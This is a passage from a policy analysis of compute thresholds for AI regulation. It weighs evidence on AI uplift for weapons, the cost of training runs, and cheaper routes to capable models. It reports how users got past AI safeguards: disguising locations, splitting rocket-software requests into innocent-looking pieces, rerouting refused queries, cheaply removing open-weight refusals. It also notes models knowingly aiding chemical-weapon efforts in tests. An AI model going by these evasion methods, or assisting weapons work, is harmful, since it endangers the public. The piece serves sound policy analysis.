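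People with access to the models did slightly better on secondary measures. Of those with a model, 68.8 percent kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent of those without one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also reached that point about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range again included no effect.

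Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Those with models had a lower opinion of them in the eighth week than in the second, while those without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

### Whether hands-on skill is the real obstacle

Sceptics of premise 1 have long argued that a lack of facts is not what stops people from making biological weapons. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through repeated practice and cannot easily write down. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes a pilot trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked at a bench, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge.

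The Cambridge trial supports this argument. The researchers chose their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar exams. About 95 percent of the people who used these models, some of the most knowledgeable in the world, still failed. If exam scores predicted practical success, the two groups' results should have differed greatly.

A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants complete the tasks separately. Someone starting from nothing would have to find the space, buy the equipment and obtain controlled materials without anyone noticing, then make every stage work in sequence. Even the nine participants who finished did not show they could do this.

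The trial's null result is a reason to doubt claims of enormous uplift but little reason to doubt a moderate one, partly because of the trial's low statistical power. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

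Before the trial, experts had expected beginners to struggle with keeping cells alive, since people traditionally learn it beside someone experienced. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it. Participants struggled much more with a task that involved analysing DNA sequences, for which the models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong materials. So gaps in the models' knowledge were at least partly to blame at one of the hardest stages, and developers have been improving that knowledge quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, cites newer work in which current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. This doesn't show that a novice could complete the procedure with a model's help, but wrong answers were one of the things holding novices back in 2025.

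Defenders of the premise add that a complete beginner is the wrong person to test. The same review argues that someone with basic university training in biology can ask sharper questions and spot a bad answer. This is plausible, but the Cambridge trial does not support it. Hong and colleagues found that people with more experience of biology did not benefit noticeably more from the models on the cell-growing task than people with less, though the numbers were small.

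AI agents can now also operate specialised biological software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an agent and such software together may have capabilities that tests of either one alone would miss.

Models from 2025 gave novices a great deal of help with on-screen questions but little detectable help with laboratory work. No comparable laboratory trial has tested the much stronger models of late 2026. Premise 1 is about a "capable enough" model, so a weak result from an older model cannot refute it. But a law has to apply to particular models, and anyone who wants to restrict training at a given level needs a reason to think that models at that level are capable enough. For novices, that reason is still mostly extrapolation.

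### Whether a model helps an expert

The sceptic's main objection is much weaker for experts, who already have the practical skills and often a laboratory. Anthropic has published the most detailed public assessments, which use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

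Since Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has treated its strongest models as past the lower threshold but short of the higher one. In the Mythos 5 system card, it wrote that the judgment about the higher threshold was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This comes close to endorsing premise 1 directly, and Anthropic had access to the model without safeguards. But the statement concerns well-resourced groups, not the lone amateur discussed in the congressional hearings.

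Biologists who tried to plan a catastrophe with a largely unsafeguarded version of Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2, which on Anthropic's scale means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. They found it very strong on logistics and on summarising research. Among the chemists who scored it, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third thought it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. Anthropic concluded that the model could not stand in for a leading specialist because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

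Anthropic admitted that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had passed the lower threshold. It "conservatively" assumed that the model had, and applied the matching protections. The label therefore reflects a precaution, not a measured finding that Mythos 5.1 lets science graduates build weapons.

The newest model, Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its system card on an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours on a difficult research problem. One version involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no team has ever scored above 3 out of 10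 for the feasibility of its proposal, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". These results suggest that the model works fast and draws on wide knowledge but cannot distinguish good ideas from mediocre ones.

Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. thezvi agreed, but complained that the company had never said what score would have changed its decision. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the previous card, MCNAIR asked for larger trials with human participants and for independent assessments. Both complaints are fair, because Anthropic writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the verdict, and it has commercial reasons to describe its products as both powerful and safe. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking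 behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the outside groups that tested the underlying model before release, but the article includes no verdict from the institute on weapons.

The company's product decisions are perhaps better evidence of what it believes. It sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research tasks, while only vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 with looser restrictions. Turning away honest biologists loses the company money and goodwill, which a firm would probably not accept if it thought the danger was imaginary.

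### What Anthropic found people doing

Tests can show what a model can do, but not whether anyone is trying to use it that way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company had shut down since the previous December. In five of the cases, people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence.

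The users in the five cases were working scientists who had disguised their locations to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Several worked on state-supported projects, and none resembled the terrorist described in the congressional debate. One group wanted help with a grant application for research at a military institute on making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and the same work could help develop vaccines or give early warning of a pandemic.

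How much help the researchers got depended on which model they could use. Safety filters limited the bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mostly clerical. In another case, Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed the request because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also did little to stop two other researchers, who worked on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep known weapons of mass destruction away from novices.

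Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want American models and will evade controls to get them, not as a sign that a biological attack was imminent. That reading seems right. The cases give limited support to the claim about experts, since trained people with laboratories found the models worth weeks of effort and some deception. Saving a virologist a week on a grant application is real uplift, but it is much less than helping someone engineer a weapon.

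One finding also bears on premise 2. After Claude refused requests about the mosquito-borne virus, the operators of the platform those scientists used changed the platform to send such requests to other companies' more permissive models, so one firm's good practice diverted its users but did not stop them.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Common Dreams quoted him calling for a ban on catastrophic uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Such a ban would restrict how people use models. Casar also backs a pause on advanced AI development, but the five cases by themselves support checking who the customers are more than they support limiting training.

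### Chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons

Researchers have studied chemical weapons much less than biological ones. Gupta and colleagues confirmed no material uplift for chemical weapons, and Anthropic's three chemists could not agree. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when operating a computer in certain tests, had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons in small ways, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This failure of safeguards shows that the models were sometimes willing to help, but not whether their help was useful.

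The evidence on nuclear weapons is even thinner, and there is a strong reason to expect little uplift. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot's advice cannot supply. Only a large industrial effort can produce these materials, and governments guard them closely. The Amazon team found no material uplift for nuclear weapons either. It did find some for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

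The clearest example of engineering help in Anthropic's misuse report involves conventional weapons, which the case for a training threshold usually leaves out. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Filters had blocked many of the group's requests, but it got around them by hiding its purpose and splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. The group already had the hardware and some expertise but lacked software engineers, whose work a model can do well.

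Premise 1 is best supported for cyberattacks, because the weapon is software and making it requires no manual skill or laboratory. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to identify when security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. The group, which Anthropic linked to a known state operation, targeted more than 20 organisations. In a separate criminal case, an attacker took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

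Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It has no matched group of hackers working without AI, so its estimate of how much the models added is rougher than anything from the Cambridge trial. But these attacks had real victims, and the attackers used hosted models with safeguards. None of them had used Fable or Mythos. Someone who held a model of that class without safeguards could presumably do much more.

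## What 20,000 GPUs for nine months amounts to in computing and money

Someone who wants a model of that class without safeguards, and can't steal or download one, has to train it. Premise 3 is that only a few can get the hardware and money to do this. The figure of 20,000 GPUs running for about nine months gives a sense of the scale, but the amount of computing and the cost both depend on the type of chip, which isn't specified.

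The example of 20,000 GPUs running for nine months is only an illustration, but Congress has heard a similar figure. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, submitted to a House science subcommittee, Fist (2025) estimated that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, on the chips available to DeepSeek would have taken around 20,000 Nvidia H800s running for three months. The H800 is the version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market.

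Nine months is roughly the longest training run that makes sense, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants a finished model by a certain date. It can start early and compute for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms improve at a combined continuous rate g, the useful work done in a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch estimates that each year algorithms become about three times as efficient and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing. The combined gain is about fourfold a year, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is about 0.72 of a year, or 8.6 months.

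Epoch estimates that limit at about six to fourteen months. The length of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and should reach the limit around 2027, which implies that a typical run lasted four or five months in mid-2025. A developer who expected to lose access to chips might run for longer than nine months, since waiting for better hardware would be pointless.

### From chips to operations

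The formula for training compute is short:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Nine months is about 274 days, or 2.37 × 10^7 seconds. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so the third term is a judgment. Forty percent is a common assumption. For 20,000 H100s, which Nvidia rates at about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format long standard for training, the sum is

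20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.37 × 10^7) ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Replacing the H100 with the generation before it or after it changes the result a great deal.

| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (operations a second) | 20,000 chips for nine months at 40% of peak | Chips needed to reach 10^26 in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | about 34,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 1.9 × 10^26 | about 10,700 |
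| B200 (2024) | about 2,250 trillion | 4.3 × 10^26 | about 4,700 |

The same 20,000 GPUs and nine months therefore fall well short of 10^26 operations on A100s and exceed it fourfold on B200s.

The number format matters almost as much. Many developers now do part of their training in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a count of FLOP normally treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. Clark warns in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that Nvidia's headline 8-bit speed for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations a second, assumes a shortcut that generally doesn't apply to training. The usable speed is half that, so putting the headline number into the formula would give four times the 16-bit answer.

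The 40 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites a Google figure of about 46 percent for PaLM, an older Google model. Meta reported using about 30.8 million H100-hours on Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out to 35 percent of peak. Fist's calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies only about 23 percent. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would barely pass 10^26 operations in nine months.

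What matters is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run. Sixty thousand H100s would do the same work in three months as 20,000 in nine if they ran as efficiently, and the rental bill would be the same. The size of a cluster, without a duration, is an even poorer guide to the model trained on it. Twenty thousand H100s have a theoretical 16-bit maximum of about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the capacity at which S. 5616, the data-center bill in the U.S. Congress, would apply.

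### The rental bill

Nine months is about 6,570 hours, so 20,000 GPUs use about 131 million GPU-hours. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that costs between $260 million and $390 million.

Prices for H100s have mostly been at or below the bottom of that range. For a 2025 run, Epoch AI assumed $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. An unsigned online guide, LLM Inference Anatomy's *Cost Stack*, gives about $1.50 for late 2025, which would bring the bill to just under $200 million. Its figures deserve some caution, because it also describes a drop from $8 to $1.50 as a fall of 60 to 70 percent, when it is more than 80. Newer, faster chips cost more per hour than older ones. At the 80 cents an hour that Clark used for A100s, an older chip, 20,000 of them would cost about $105 million for nine months but deliver less than a third of the computing that H100s would.

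The estimated price of a fixed amount of computing also depends on the assumptions, and reasonable ones can give figures three times apart. Clark calculated that 10^26 operations on H100s would cost $69 million, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40 percent efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour. He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and broken hardware, which gave $104 million. With 16-bit numbers, the same calculation gives about $140 million, or $210 million with his allowance.

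The calculation can also start from a sum of money, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million test. At $2 an hour each, that would rent about 7,600 H100s for nine months. They would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit numbers, or about 1.4 × 10^26 in 8-bit numbers. A developer who spends exactly $100 million could therefore perform fewer or more than 10^26 operations, depending on the number format, which doesn't affect the rent.

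### How real models compare

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of most large models. The last column of the table below shows how long each would have taken to train on 20,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.6 × 10^24, from Fist's comparison | 5 days |
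| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 month |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2 months |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 7 months |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 24 months |

Training on 20,000 H100s for nine months would use more computing than almost any run before 2025, but well under half as much as the largest known run. GPT-4 would have needed about a ninth of the computing in this example.

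Estimates for recent models are imprecise because developers have become secretive. When a company publishes neither a model's hardware nor its size, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It had even less information about Claude Opus 4, for which it gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an outsider can't tell whether that model passed 10^26. For entries it labels speculative, Epoch AI warns that the true figure may be thirty times higher or lower.

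The estimates don't quite agree even for Grok 4, although its developer xAI (now SpaceXAI) said more about it than most developers say about their models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, which would take 20,000 chips about 17 months, not 24. To complete 5 × 10^26 operations in that time, the chips would have had to average 57 percent of their 16-bit peak. xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Epoch describes xAI's public statements as often vague.

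Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It calculated the figure once from rental prices and once from the wear on purchased chips plus electricity, and the close agreement suggests that $2 an hour was a fair price at the time. By contrast, Fist told the subcommittee that DeepSeek-V3's developer had reported $5.6 million in chip costs, about a tenth of what equivalent American models had cost eight months earlier. He thought this was impressive but close to the usual trend, since the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. That trend is a problem for any fixed threshold, but it does little to lower the cost of being at the frontier, because leading developers tend to spend the savings on bigger or better models.

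As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace had continued after Grok 4, someone would have finished a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by the summer of 2026, more than ten times the H100 illustration. If such a run has taken place, it has not been disclosed.

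The spending figures are also ambiguous. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive run by mid-2026 should have cost about eighteen times as much as GPT-4. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the highest published estimate had risen only about tenfold. Secrecy explains some of the gap, but developers have also changed what they spend on. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Other laboratories had put more into making their algorithms efficient.

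### What the price of a run leaves out

A figure such as $260 million covers one successful training run, if the data, software and design already exist and a cloud company is willing to rent out the chips.

Experiments are probably the largest omission. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, described them as essential before a long and expensive run, because the developer needs to be sure that the algorithm is right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and that other laboratories show a similar pattern. On that evidence, the computing needed to develop a frontier model costs at least twice as much as the final training run.

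Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments, while research staff made up 29 to 49 percent and energy only 2 to 6 percent. If those proportions still hold, staff salaries and shares add between 40 and 95 percent to the cost of computing. The proportions may have changed because computing costs have grown so much since 2023, though the pay of well-known researchers has also grown a lot.

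The $5.6 million price of DeepSeek's final training run leaves out most of what the company paid for, so it doesn't prove that anyone can now build a frontier model. DeepSeek published an unusual amount about its methods, but a guest in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* pointed out that reproducing the model without DeepSeek's data and training code would cost far more than renting the GPUs.

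Buying the hardware costs much more than renting it. The guide with the rental prices lists an H100 at $25,000 to $31,000, so 20,000 of them would cost $500 million to $620 million, not including servers and cables. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is a better guide to the full cost. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion and its computing power at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch uses to compare different chips. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and at the same rate a site for 20,000 would cost about $1 billion. The owner would still have the chips when the run ended, so Epoch's estimates of a model's cost count only the part of the chips' life that the model uses up. But a group that no cloud company would accept as a customer would need the full $1 billion up front.

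Electricity is a small part of the bill, but it shows the physical scale. By the factors that Epoch AI applied to Grok 4 for cooling, networking and average load, each H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly as much as an average American home. Twenty thousand would draw about 26 megawatts, which would take an industrial building with its own substation but is only about 2% of New Carlisle's roughly 1,100 megawatts.

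### Who could pay

For the leading developers, such a run is now a minor expense. Epoch AI estimates their computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, as follows:

| Developer | Median estimate | 20,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 2.0% |
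| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3.3% |

OpenAI's entire stock of AI chips could in principle have done the nine months' work of 20,000 H100s in a little over three days. Two years earlier, when OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents, 20,000 H100s would have been about a fifth of its stock. Epoch reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a $390 million run would cost less than one percent of that.

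The field thins out below these five, but it still includes more than "a handful of companies". By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure of 10^26, from a dozen developers. These included France's Mistral, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had a numerical estimate above 10^26, but several from OpenAI and Google had no estimate and may well have exceeded it too.

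Many more organisations could raise $260 million if they wanted to, including large companies in most industries and most sizeable governments. So could a good number of billionaires. A terrorist group almost certainly could not, and even if it did, it would still need a team of specialists and a supplier willing to sell without checking who the buyer was. Premise 3 is right about terrorists, but the cost alone does little to rule out states or rich eccentrics.

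Chips may be the tighter constraint. Five American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Anyone else who wanted 20,000 advanced chips for nine months would probably have to rent them from one of these five companies or a smaller competitor. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also report, in *The Epoch Brief*, that 72 percent of global AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

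DeepSeek's founder has said much the same, according to Fist, who quotes him as saying that the company's problem was the American embargo on high-end chips and had never been funding. The embargo makes it harder for Chinese developers to match the largest American runs, but it hardly rules out one the size of the illustration. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 is at least as large as New Carlisle, 7 percent is still some 50,000 H100-equivalents. Chips are also smuggled into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth came through Malaysia, enough at the guide's prices for several clusters of 20,000 H100s.

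How many organisations can afford a frontier run depends on whether "frontier" means the best models of the day or a fixed amount of computing. The cost of training the best models has risen faster than almost anyone's budget, and in 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. More organisations can afford a fixed amount, such as 10^26 operations, each year as chips improve and multiply. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2030.

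## Routes to a dangerous model that need less computing

A high bill for renting computing power does not keep a dangerous capability scarce if people can get it more cheaply, and they have several ways to do so. Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. A developer can skip part of the work by training on a stronger model's answers or by starting from an open-weight model. Someone can also run a weaker model for longer, or train a small model only on biology. Premise 3 holds over time only if these routes save little or take years to become available.

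### Better algorithms and data

Suppose a capability takes 20,000 GPUs nine months today, and better methods cut the computing it needs threefold a year. A developer who waits a year needs about 6,700 of the same GPUs. After two years 2,200 are enough, and after three years 740. Renting 740 GPUs for nine months at $2 an hour would cost just under $10 million, even if chips had not become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same rate to a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022, and finds that about 1,000 would have been enough two years later.

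The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate, and several newer ones are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so differences in their capability should come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly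 fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

The best single estimate is probably about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate and its range come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from early 2026 that reviews the earlier work and also tries to allow for the training that follows the main run.

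| Yearly fall in computing needed | GPUs after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 3× (older estimate) | 6,700 | 2,200 | 740 |
| 10× (best estimate) | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 50× (high end) | 400 | 8 | less than 1 |

The rate behind the figure in the bottom right corner is unlikely to last three years for any one capability. But even at the rate in the top row, the cost falls by seven-eighths in that time.

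Researchers get such different rates partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds 16- to 60-fold by tracking the least computing anyone has needed to reach each level of capability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development.) A commenter on LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models, among them Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, produce most of the essay's result.

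Figures that Epoch AI published in May 2026 support the objection. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147 on Epoch's index of general capability after an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released the same month, scored 146 with about a hundredth of the computing. Methods did not improve a hundredfold within that month, so Grok 4 must have been inefficient for its size. Researchers studying the progress of algorithms should probably exclude it for that reason, but lawmakers should include it. They need to know how much less computing a second developer will use once the first has reached a dangerous capability, and the first may well have been wasteful.

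GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, are a fairer comparison. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150. A speculative estimate puts its training at 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored 148, after training with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, an eleventh as many. The margins of error on the two scores overlap. Twenty thousand H100s could do the computing for Kimi K2.5 in eight or nine days, and about 620 could do it in nine months.

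A small group may gain less from better methods than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes account for most of the gains from 2017 to 2023, and that both save proportionally more computing on larger runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Those runs are tiny, so the paper extrapolates a very long way to reach the size of real models. Epoch AI thinks better data explains at least as much of the progress, since models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. A small developer can also use better data if it can obtain it.

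### Training on a stronger model's answers

Developers can get better training data by having a stronger model write it. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing it with Claude.

Distilling a model doesn't take much text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. MiniMax may have extracted as many as 100 billion from Claude. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent on a hard science test, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 34 percent, so a very small copy loses much of R1's ability.

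Epoch roughly estimates that distillation cuts the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. On one set of mathematics problems, the distilled models matched others that had used hundreds of times as much computing or more. This larger saving matters because someone who wants a weapon needs help in one field and can accept a model that is mediocre at everything else.

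However, distillation works only if the stronger model answers the attacker's questions. A commercial model with working safeguards refuses the questions whose answers an attacker would most want to copy, and a company can keep its strongest model for vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, did badly on difficult hacking tasks. Distillation also requires an original model, and somebody has to pay for the large training run that produces it.

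### Adapting an open-weight model

Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, as Gopal and colleagues and the House committees found. That makes the model willing without making it any more capable. Teaching it more is cheap as well. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model of 32 billion weights on 4 billion tokens takes

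6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in about three weeks.

Further training mostly sharpens and redirects abilities that a model already has, so it is unlikely to turn a weak model into a frontier one. This route is therefore as dangerous as the best model available for download. In its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right.

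Hardware is not much of an obstacle to storing or running a model that has already been trained. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, the weights of the best open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it.

### More computing at the time of use

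A finished model often does better if it uses more computing on each question, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by trying many times and keeping the best attempt. This partly makes up for less training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers immediately might take only 10^24 with enough computing at the time of use. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but Ansari is right that no current threshold counts the computing a model does when it is used.

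*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of getting a given benchmark score from frontier models has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. In July 2026 the British and American government testers set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time, and 22 attempts about 90 percent. These figures are uncertain because they rest on a single success. The simulation also had no defenders, and a real network's defenders might notice the failed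 attempts. Still, a hacker knows at once when an attack has worked and can keep paying for more tries.

A novice growing cells has no quick way to tell which of a model's answers works. If the model offers twenty versions of a procedure, the novice must either know enough to pick the right one or try them at the bench, which takes days or weeks for each. More computing at the time of use is therefore a better substitute for model training when the task is a cyberattack than when it is biological.

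### Specialised biological models

Some models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of human language. They learn to predict or propose new sequences, which makes them useful for designing medicines and, potentially, for making a pathogen more dangerous. They are small compared with chatbots. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the six-operations rule, that is roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of 10^26. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants because they worried about misuse.

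President Biden's executive order set a second, lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Eleven rented H100s could do that much computing in nine months for about $140,000. A threshold of 10^26 misses all such models, but one of 10^23 applies to university laboratories.

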